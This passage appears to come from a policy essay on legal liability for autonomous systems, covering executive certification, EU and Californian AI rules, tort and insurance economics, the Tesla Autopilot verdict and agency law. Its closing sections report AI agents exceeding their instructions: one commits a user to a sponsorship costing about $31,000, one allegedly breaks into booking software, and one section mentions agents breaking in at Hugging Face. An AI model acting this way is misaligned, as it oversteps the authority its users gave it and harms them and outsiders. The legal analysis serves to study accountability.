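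The government also opened a pilot scheme that month and expected the first services to carry passengers before the end of the year. It can grant permits for London only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet started in Europe and that London could be the first. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets. On the government's timetable, passengers may ride in these cars before the offence of hiding safety evidence comes into force. Prosecutors could still use the general law on fraud or corporate manslaughter, but the Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, had recommended new offences because the existing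 ones left gaps.

### A chief executive's yearly signature

American regulators chose the broker's chief executive to answer for automated trading. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders straight to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes. The broker must review those controls regularly, and once a year its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. The chief executive vouches for the limits within which the programs trade rather than for individual trades, which happen far too fast for that.

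On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new software. A technician had copied it to seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new orders switched it on. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While handling 212 customer orders, the eighth server sent out millions of others, which led to about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

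In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule. It found that the company had no adequate check on orders at the last point before they went to the exchange, and that the chief executive's certificate for 2012 did not state that the controls complied with the rule, as required. The SEC charged no individual, and the fine was less than 3% of the trading loss.

A yearly signature helps only if the chief executive spends the months before signing finding out what could go wrong, for example by asking who checks that new software has reached every server and what stops the program if it hasn't. The SEC's order shows that the certificate Knight's chief executive signed had not led anyone to fix those controls, and a more careful certificate alone would not have gotten the missing file copied. The order also shows that the certificate was defective before the accident,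 which is why a regulator should read certificates when they arrive.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior British bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or blaming collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019, makes this harder. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulators a written statement of that manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager, but only if it proves that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken.

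The wider regime also covers staff who approve the deployment of trading algorithms, a job much like the port director's. Firms must certify each year that these staff are fit to do it.

A manager can be fined personally for relying too much on a supplier's assurances. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform that its sister company Sabis had built and would run. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca had letters from Sabis about its readiness, but the regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure the bank tested those assurances. The port director would be in a similar position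 if she approved the fleet on the basis of a letter from the developer.

It is hard to tell how much the regime has changed behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Few managers have paid fines, which could mean that managers behave better or that regulators find cases hard to prove. There is also no control group, since all the banks came under the regime on the same day. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors is much better evidence about incentives than anything available on senior managers.

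### Four jobs at an AI company

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a similar division of duties for companies whose models could cause harm on a large scale. Measure 8.1 requires developers that sign the code to assign four responsibilities for managing those risks:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee |
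| Ownership | Managing the risks from the models and the response to serious incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking on it | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the work is adequate | The head of internal audit |

The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Boeing had no such separation when its own employees checked the 737 MAX for the regulator. Measure 8.2 adds that people with these responsibilities must get the staff, money, information and computing power they need. This would help to prevent cases like that of the port's "system owner", who held the title but could only write memos. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

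Measure 8.1 does not specify which of the four can stop a model's release. The head of product might own the risk, the chief risk officer might object, and the board committee might hear about it a month later. A company could meet the measure while its staff remained unsure who had the authority to refuse a release.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) tries to clarify these duties. It identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of the commitment that most needs explaining, interprets its wording and purpose, and gives developers a detailed checklist. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The safety framework that developers write under the code has to describe who holds each responsibility, so an investigator could start from that document.

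*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for giving the fourth job to internal auditors, who can examine a company's management as well as its models and keep checking as the models change. They would have the continuous access that outside testers such as METR have to negotiate. But their employer can dismiss them, so they need a board that wants to hear bad news.

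### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make or use high-risk AI. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

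These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have started. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including AI for hiring, education, credit decisions and policing (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it delayed the date by a year, to 2 August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The amendment did not change the human oversight duties themselves (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Act as too demanding and argues that the amendment only gave Brussels more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

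The delay gives legislators a chance to reconsider the limits of human monitoring. Article 26 at least requires overseers to have authority. But while companies that breach these articles can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the Act creates no personal offence for the manager who assigned one tired employee to watch 40 screens. That employee could easily become the company's moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

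### California and the Delaware boardroom

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing the risk of catastrophe. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Like the British Act, the law forbids false or misleading statements about safety, but it excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The company pays a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, which must exceed $500 million for the developer to count as large. The law doesn't require anyone to sign personally, and it carries no prison sentence. It does protect employees who report dangers, and they may be the only people who can know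 that a published framework is untrue.

Company law can hold directors liable for failing to oversee the company. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, holds directors to a duty of oversight named after a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the board made no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or set one up and consciously ignored it. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, so a board that received regular safety reports and misjudged them will usually not be liable. Since 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery has applied a similar duty to senior executives within their own areas of responsibility.

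For years shareholders almost never won such cases, but courts have recently let more of them go ahead where safety is central to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a claim over the 737 MAX to proceed because the shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the bereaved families.

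An AI developer's board that never discussed the risks of its models could face a similar claim, especially if the company had broken SB 53. Having the risk oversight committee in the EU code would be a good defence if the committee met and read what it received. The Caremark duty can push directors to start asking about risks, but it does little to improve the questions they ask.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and empty posts

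Critics of personal liability worry that companies will appoint someone to take the blame. The British Act makes this possible, since section 15 does not require the nominated person to be senior. A due diligence defence protects that person only if they had the means to be diligent. Suppose the developer nominates its head of safety, who compares the report with the raw logs from the test track, asks engineers from another project to check a sample, and asks in writing whether anyone has left out a failed test. If an engineer deleted the twelve failures before the logs reached her, she has a strong defence. She would not have one if she had just signed a report that arrived an hour before the deadline. A junior employee with no right to see the logs may do everything in his power and still struggle to persuade a court that he took all reasonable precautions. The regulations should therefore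 require companies to nominate somebody who can open the files and refuse to submit the report.

The defence can also help a company push blame downwards. In *Tesco v Nattrass*, a British case from 1971, a supermarket charged a customer full price for washing powder that its poster offered at a discount. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because Tesco had a proper system for supervising its shops, and because the store manager who had failed to check the shelves counted as a separate person from the company. The decision is sensible if the system was good and the manager ignored it, but much less so if head office had left him too few staff to do the checking. The same reasoning could let a developer's directors avoid blame by pointing to a well-written procedure and the one engineer who didn't follow it. A court should ask whether anyone could have followed the procedure with the time and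 staff available.

The British Act also reduces the pressure to find a culprit by providing for inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them, not to establish blame. An engineer may tell an inspector about a shortcut that she would hide from the police.

Defensive paperwork is a less dramatic but more common problem. A manager who may one day have to prove her diligence will want a record of everything, and some of those records will be useless. Complaints about this burden have some basis, since the British government proposed in July 2025 to halve the administrative burden of the Senior Managers Regime. But a court or regulator that applies the defence properly looks at what the manager did. Abarca had letters from his supplier and still paid a fine because he relied on them. A short note showing that the head of safety had found twelve failed tests and stopped the application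 would protect her better than a 300-page report she had not read. Regulators can encourage such notes by publishing their reasons when they decide *not* to punish someone, so that managers know how much is enough.

Posts may also become hard to fill, since insurance cannot cover a prison sentence. The American experience with company accounts suggests that this fear is exaggerated for large firms. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify their accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones, and companies still fill these jobs. But American prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the accounts were wrong, whereas section 26 of the British Act requires the nominated person to prove her innocence. Parliament dropped a similar reversal of the burden of proof for senior bankers before it took effect, after the industry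 objected that it would deter good candidates.

One reason to keep the reversed burden for safety evidence is that the head of safety knows what she checked, while a prosecutor would have to reconstruct it from the company's files years later. But a 14-year maximum is severe for someone who may have been only careless, and the same Act protects a senior manager who was careless about the same tests. Parliament could correct both problems by adding neglect to section 27 and reserving the longest sentences for people who knew the evidence was false or did not care whether it was.

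## Who should pay for the harm?

Compensation is a matter for civil liability, since imprisoning the developer's head of safety would not pay for the cyclist's operations. Civil liability can also prevent injuries, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on avoiding them. How much it spends depends on the rule courts apply and how much it has to lose.

### A precaution worth $8,000

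Suppose a haulage firm runs one driverless lorry. Each year the lorry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. For $5,000 a year, an engineer could use simulations to find situations the lorry handles badly and correct how it handles them. This would cut the yearly chance of an accident to 1 in 5,000 and the expected harm to $2,000. The precaution would prevent $8,000 of expected harm a year for $5,000, so the firm should take it.

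Whether it does depends on what each choice costs the firm, including the engineer and the damages it can expect to pay:

| Rule | Yearly cost without the search | Yearly cost with it | Does the firm pay for the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $7,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, if the court would notice the omission | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, if the court would not notice | $0 | $5,000 | No |
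| Strict liability, but the firm has only $2 million | $2,000 | $5,400 | No |
| Negligence, court would notice, firm has only $2 million | $2,000 | $5,000 | No |

Under strict liability the firm pays for the accident however careful it was, so it hires the engineer because that is cheaper. Under negligence it pays only if a court finds it careless. Negligence works equally well if the court can tell what the firm left out, though a lot of assurance work is hard to see from outside. A judge can easily see whether a lorry has a second brake sensor, but can hardly tell, three years later, whether an engineer should have spent another week looking for rare situations. Even a court that noticed the omission half the time would be too lenient, because the firm's expected damages would be $5,000, no more than the engineer costs.

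The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by the incentives they create. The general problem, as *liability for accidents* (2008) sets it out, is to choose the spending on care, x, that makes

x + p(x) × h

as small as possible, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it does. If courts judge care perfectly, both rules lead a firm that can pay its debts to choose the right x. Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability has the advantage in practice, since it encourages every kind of care, whereas negligence reaches only the precautions that courts can police.

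The rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. Suppose the lorry earns the firm $6,000 a year before it pays the engineer and $1,000 after. The lorry still causes $2,000 of expected harm a year, so society would be better off if it stayed in the garage. Under negligence, a careful firm runs it anyway because it owes nothing for that harm, but under strict liability the firm would lose $1,000 a year and so would stop. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* makes this point about any injurer who takes due care and then ignores the harm that remains. A lawyer writing in Hawthorne raises a related doubt about AI agents in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders.

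Strict liability can backfire if it applies only to machines. Suppose a careful human driver would cause $4,000 of expected harm a year and a driverless lorry would cause $2,000. If the firm must pay for all the harm the machine causes but only for harm caused by a driver's carelessness, it expects to pay $2,000 for the safer lorry and nothing for the more dangerous one. This seems a better objection than the general complaint that strict liability discourages innovation, but it is an argument for applying the same rule to both lorries. Germany and France already make a vehicle's keeper or insurer pay for most injuries to pedestrians, regardless of who was careless.

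Shavell's 1980 comparison leaves out the cost of running the courts, people's dislike of risk, and fairness. Strict liability may produce more claims, though each should be simpler because nobody has to argue about what a careful firm would have done. Strict liability also usually lets courts reduce a careless victim's damages, so that people have a reason to take care. A port worker injured while taking a short cut across lane six might lose part of their compensation.

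American judges have particular difficulty extending strict liability to driverless vehicles because they impose it on dangerous activities only if those activities are uncommon. Shavell found this requirement in no other country he examined. Driverless lorries might qualify in their first year but stop qualifying once they became common in ports.

### When the firm cannot pay

If the haulage firm has only $2 million, it can lose only $2 million, whatever the accident costs. Under strict liability, the engineer's search then cuts its expected payment by $1,600 a year, from $2,000 to $400. The search costs $5,000, so the firm lets the engineer go. Under negligence, the search saves $2,000, which is still less than it costs. The firm would need at least $6.25 million at stake for the search to be worthwhile under strict liability, or $5 million under negligence with a perfectly informed court.

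Large companies can create the same problem on purpose. The port could put its fleet into a subsidiary that leases the vehicles and owns almost nothing. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, because even if a court finds it liable, the victim will not get the money.

Compulsory insurance can solve both problems, provided the insurer checks what the firm does. Suppose the law requires cover for the full $10 million. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the premium is $10,000 a year without the search and $2,000 with it. Spending $5,000 on the search now saves the firm $8,000 in premiums, so it hires the engineer again. Unlike a court, the insurer can ask to see the engineer's work before an accident happens.

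If the insurer can't tell which firms do the search, it has to charge them all the same premium, and no firm gains by paying the engineer. Insurance may then make things worse, because a firm with $7 million of its own at stake would have paid for the search, but with full insurance and a flat premium it has no reason to. Lawmakers who require insurance should therefore make sure insurers can see the test results and incident logs.

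The amount of cover required also matters. California has long required companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before they test driverless cars. A firm with that much cover and nothing else would not hire the engineer, because doing so would save it only $4,000 in premiums. British motorists, by contrast, must carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also spares the victim from working out whom to sue. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer. The cyclist on the depot road would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer and the developer would argue about that later, with their own lawyers and engineers. The scheme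 will have no practical effect until ministers approve the first vehicles it covers.

### "The AI did it" is no defence in California

A company may also try to avoid paying by blaming the machine. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay C$812. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the case and reports no defendant who succeeded with this argument. California's legislators still decided to rule it out in advance.

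California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has applied since January 2026. Under it, people who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

A defendant may still raise other defences by showing that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved, but the final wording expressly allows such evidence. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim.

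If the fitter with the polished steel sued the port for negligence in California, AB 316 would prevent the port from arguing that vehicle 31 had acted by itself. The port could still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody foresaw a mirror, and it would probably win. AB 316 doesn't decide who pays when everybody has a valid defense.

### Europe makes software a product

The fitter would do better under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that legislators updated the EU's 1985 rules in 2024. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The port's current vehicles fall under the old rules unless a later update changes them so much that they count as new products.

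The directive settles an old argument by defining software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes inside a vehicle or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A developer that controls its software after the sale also stays liable for defects that arise later, so it may have to pay for harm caused by a bad update or by its failure to supply a safety update. Courts can take into account that a product keeps learning.

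Suppose the port is in Rotterdam, buys a new fleet in 2027, and the mirror accident happens there. The fitter has to prove that he was hurt, that the vehicle was defective and that the defect caused his injury. He doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Someone on a marked crossing is surely entitled to expect a driverless vehicle to stop.

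He may still struggle to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Once he has shown enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over the relevant evidence, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the vehicle broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
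- the vehicle obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Under a further rule, if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the fitter needs to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may abolish this defence. The developer's own failure to think of the defect is not enough. Engineers have known for years that polished metal can deflect a laser beam, so the defence would probably fail. The developer would then have to compensate the fitter, which would close the liability gap. The responsibility gap would remain, because on most philosophers' accounts nobody deserved blame for his injury.

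The directive leaves out many losses. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data that they do not use purely for business. A shipping company therefore cannot claim for a crushed container. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves, so a job applicant cannot claim when a hiring program unlawfully rejects them.

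It also mainly applies to developers, importers and sellers. Using the vehicles would not make the port liable under it, unless the port had substantially modified them. Someone seeking compensation from an operator usually has to rely on national law and prove that the operator was careless.

### Should the EU revive its AI liability rules?

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with those claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

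On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, which had shown "a big reluctance" to proceed, and said the AI Act and the new product rules already covered some of the same issues. Socialist members called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede, said the Socialists and the Greens were living on "a different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers were falling behind.

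Stanciuc describes a split among the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, with Kokalari arguing that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mostly works through fines, which, as its co-lead negotiator Brando Benifei pointed out, can punish a company without compensating anyone. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk lists a centre-right politician, the German conservative Axel Voss, among the members who see gaps in the law.

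The new Product Liability Directive will treat a defective AI system much like a defective phone charger if it injures someone. This makes the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak's comparison of AI to an exploding charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay, a little out of date. A stronger example of harm that the directive may not cover is the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, and a model under test may not count as being on the market.

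The withdrawn directive would have given Hugging Face only limited help, since a claimant would still have had to show that the developer was at fault. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, which would be more a new law than a revival of the directive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, so at least one developer accepts that liability needs to be settled. The hard question will be whether such a law requires proof of carelessness. If it does, victims will need details of the developer's tests, which would make disclosure the law's most important requirement.

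### Dividing the bill in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Many accidents have more than one cause, and courts then have to divide the cost. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

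Autopilot assists a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road, so this was a case of shared control. According to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the harm. McGee admitted that he would have seen the signs if he had looked up. He had also pressed the accelerator, overriding cruise control set to 45 miles an hour. Tesla added that industry guidance in 2019 left drivers to decide when and where to use such systems.

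The victims' lawyers answered that a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness. Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on outside its operating domain, and judged their attention by the force of their hands on the wheel, a poor indicator of where they were looking. Federal accident investigators had recommended restricting such systems to suitable roads in 2017, and General Motors already did so with its own. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for obstacles. Stempel (2025) reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, refused for this reason to treat his admitted carelessness as automatically the sole cause.

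In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted both the operating-domain theory and the attention theory. The jury valued the family's loss at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

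The remaining $86.4 million was McGee's share, and he had already settled separately with the victims. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so if a driver can't afford his, the victims don't receive that part. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer would owe the victim the full amount even if someone else was also at fault, and could try to recover part of it from the driver. This protects bystanders better, but it can leave the manufacturer paying for the carelessness of a driver who can't afford his share.

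A driver who sued Tesla and was found two-thirds to blame, as in the Benavides case, would collect nothing in most American states, because they bar claims by people who were mostly at fault, as Marquette University Law School notes. Most of the fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A manufacturer may therefore pay nothing even when a jury considers its design one-third responsible for a death, so it has less reason to fix the design than one would expect from the Benavides verdict alone.

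Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would cut the total from about $243 million to $170 million.

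Electrek also reports that Bloom penalised Tesla for deliberate violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. Without that researcher, the jury might have seen a weaker case. A robotaxi passenger's family would depend even more on the company's data, because no driver could testify about what happened. There would also be no driver to take two-thirds of the blame.

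### Should a certificate protect the company?

Some lawmakers want to give companies that submit to outside assurance a legal protection that lawyers call a safe harbour. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that an AI developer certified by an approved private body would be presumed not liable for harm its system caused, unless the victim could prove otherwise.

A safe harbour is attractive because companies would know in advance what the law required. Experts would judge a system before any accident, rather than jurors judging it after hearing how somebody died. A safe harbour could work better than ordinary negligence if firms without a certificate were strictly liable. Suppose the haulage firm's certificate required the engineer's search and the assurer checked it every year. The firm would then pay $5,000 for the search to avoid $10,000 in expected damages. Under negligence, it could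 skip the search and owe nothing if the court failed to notice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) defends Tesla on narrower grounds, arguing that Florida law forbids punitive damages against a manufacturer that met every applicable industry standard. It also calls the verdict an "innovation tax", because adding one safety feature exposed Tesla to punishment for not adding more. Extra features can also create risks. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. The brief is right that jurors can underrate such trade-offs. But if a competitor was already selling a system with limits on where it worked, the brief is wrong to suggest that nobody could have expected such limits on Autopilot.

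An entire industry can also have low standards. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeal court still held the tugs' owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

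A certificate has the same weakness as a negligence court, because it protects people only against the faults its assurer looked for. If the assurer never asks about the engineer's search, a firm protected by the certificate gains nothing by paying for that search. The dam at Brumadinho had a certificate. If the law had treated it as a complete defence, the bereaved families would have had no claim against Vale, and the company would have had much more to gain from a lenient inspector.

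The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues in its analysis of AB 316 that immunity in general discourages careful planning and forces injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. SB 813's presumption is milder than immunity because a victim can overturn it, but she would need the test results and logs to do so. If she has no right to see them, the presumption is little better for her than immunity.

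American law already contains strong safe harbours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a balloon catheter that had burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that the federal regulator's detailed approval of the device blocked most claims under state law. Patients hurt by an approved device may therefore get nothing, even if its design was poor. The arrangement for childhood vaccines is fairer. Since the 1980s, a federal fund financed by a tax on each dose has compensated people with recognised injuries, and manufacturers have had broad protection from lawsuits in return.

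A safe harbour for autonomous systems could be modelled on the vaccine scheme. A company that disclosed every test to an independent assurer and kept its system within its operating domain might be protected from punitive damages, since it has done little that deserves punishment. It should still compensate the people harmed, or pay into a fund that does. The EU's directive is close to this. A court can presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule, but developers have no general defence that they followed the rules.

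### What insurers will cover in 2026

Insurers know more about driverless vehicles than about other autonomous systems. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, published in December 2024. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers. Insurers can use figures like these to set a price, and compulsory motor insurance already provides a market.

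Other uses of AI are harder to insure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One changes a business's general liability policy so that it no longer covers bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, when they arise from AI that produces text, images or other content. This would probably not affect the port's vehicles, because they use AI to recognise people and steer rather than generate content. But if a chatbot told a visitor to walk down lane six and the visitor was injured, the policy might not cover the injury.

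The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for the policies that protect directors and professionals, removing cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI by anyone. If the port's insurance contained this exclusion, the director or the company might have to pay to defend her approval of the fleet. Each insurer decides whether to use such wording, so two businesses with the same software may have quite different protection.

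Specialist insurance has started to fill some of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% in the insurer's assessment to 85%, but not if the chatbot had been mediocre all along, so customers need to read the assessment carefully too.

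Insurers worry more that many copies of a system may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lorries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects one a year and will almost never see more than five. If instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a single software fault makes all 1,000 lorries crash on the same day, the average loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer would then face a bill of $10 billion, which it cannot pay from premiums of $10 million a year.

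Nuclear power poses a similar problem. American law requires the operator of each large reactor site to buy $500 million of private insurance, and makes all the operators contribute if an accident costs more. Developers of widely used AI models could share losses in the same way, which would give them a financial reason to care about one another's testing. No such pool exists for AI, so a business whose insurance excludes losses caused by AI has to cover them itself. If it goes bankrupt, the victim bears whatever it couldn't pay.

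## Who answers when an AI agent exceeds its instructions?

An AI agent can cost its user a lot of money by agreeing to something on the user's behalf. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

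Heyneman had authorised the agent to look for a way in, but not to spend $31,000. The developer could not have foreseen this businessman or this price, but anyone who builds an agent that can negotiate unattended should expect it to accept a bad offer eventually. The agent's timestamped log of instructions, messages and approvals should show whether Heyneman had chosen a setting that let the agent commit money, whether he had seen a warning, and what the agent told the businessman about its authority.

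### Could the agent commit him to the deal?

Under agency law, a principal, the person an agent acts for, must honour a contract that the agent makes with actual or apparent authority. The agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct give it good reason to think the principal wants the deal. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct give the other party good reason to believe the agent can make the deal. An agent cannot create apparent authority by simply claiming to have it.

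Heyneman's request gave the agent no actual authority to buy a sponsorship. If he had told the businessman that his assistant would settle the details, or had paid for similar deals before, the agent might have had apparent authority. If the businessman had only the agent's word, the agent probably had no apparent authority. Heyneman was wise to object at once, because a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and accepts its benefits usually has to honour it.

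This analysis assumes that a court would treat the program like a human assistant, but American law has mostly treated programs as tools of the people who use them. Under a statute that nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The difference could be expensive for users, because a boss can sometimes disown a deal that an assistant had no authority to make, while a deal made with a tool is treated as the user's own act.

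Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs had made deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the deals, and the court held that this breached its contract. To decide whether anyone had taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs could do only what he had written. That method would not work for Heyneman's agent, since nobody wrote an instruction to buy sponsorships. Courts would do better to apply the rule on apparent authority by analogy. An outsider would then have a reason to check with a person before relying on a program's $31,000 commitment.

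### Employees, buses and frolics

The rules on authority do not help an outsider if the agent harms them without making any deal. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a user in Australia who asked an agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone who had a place. That person had no contract with the user or the developer.

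If the agent had been an employee, the employer would probably have had to pay. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay because he was doing its work, even though he did it improperly.

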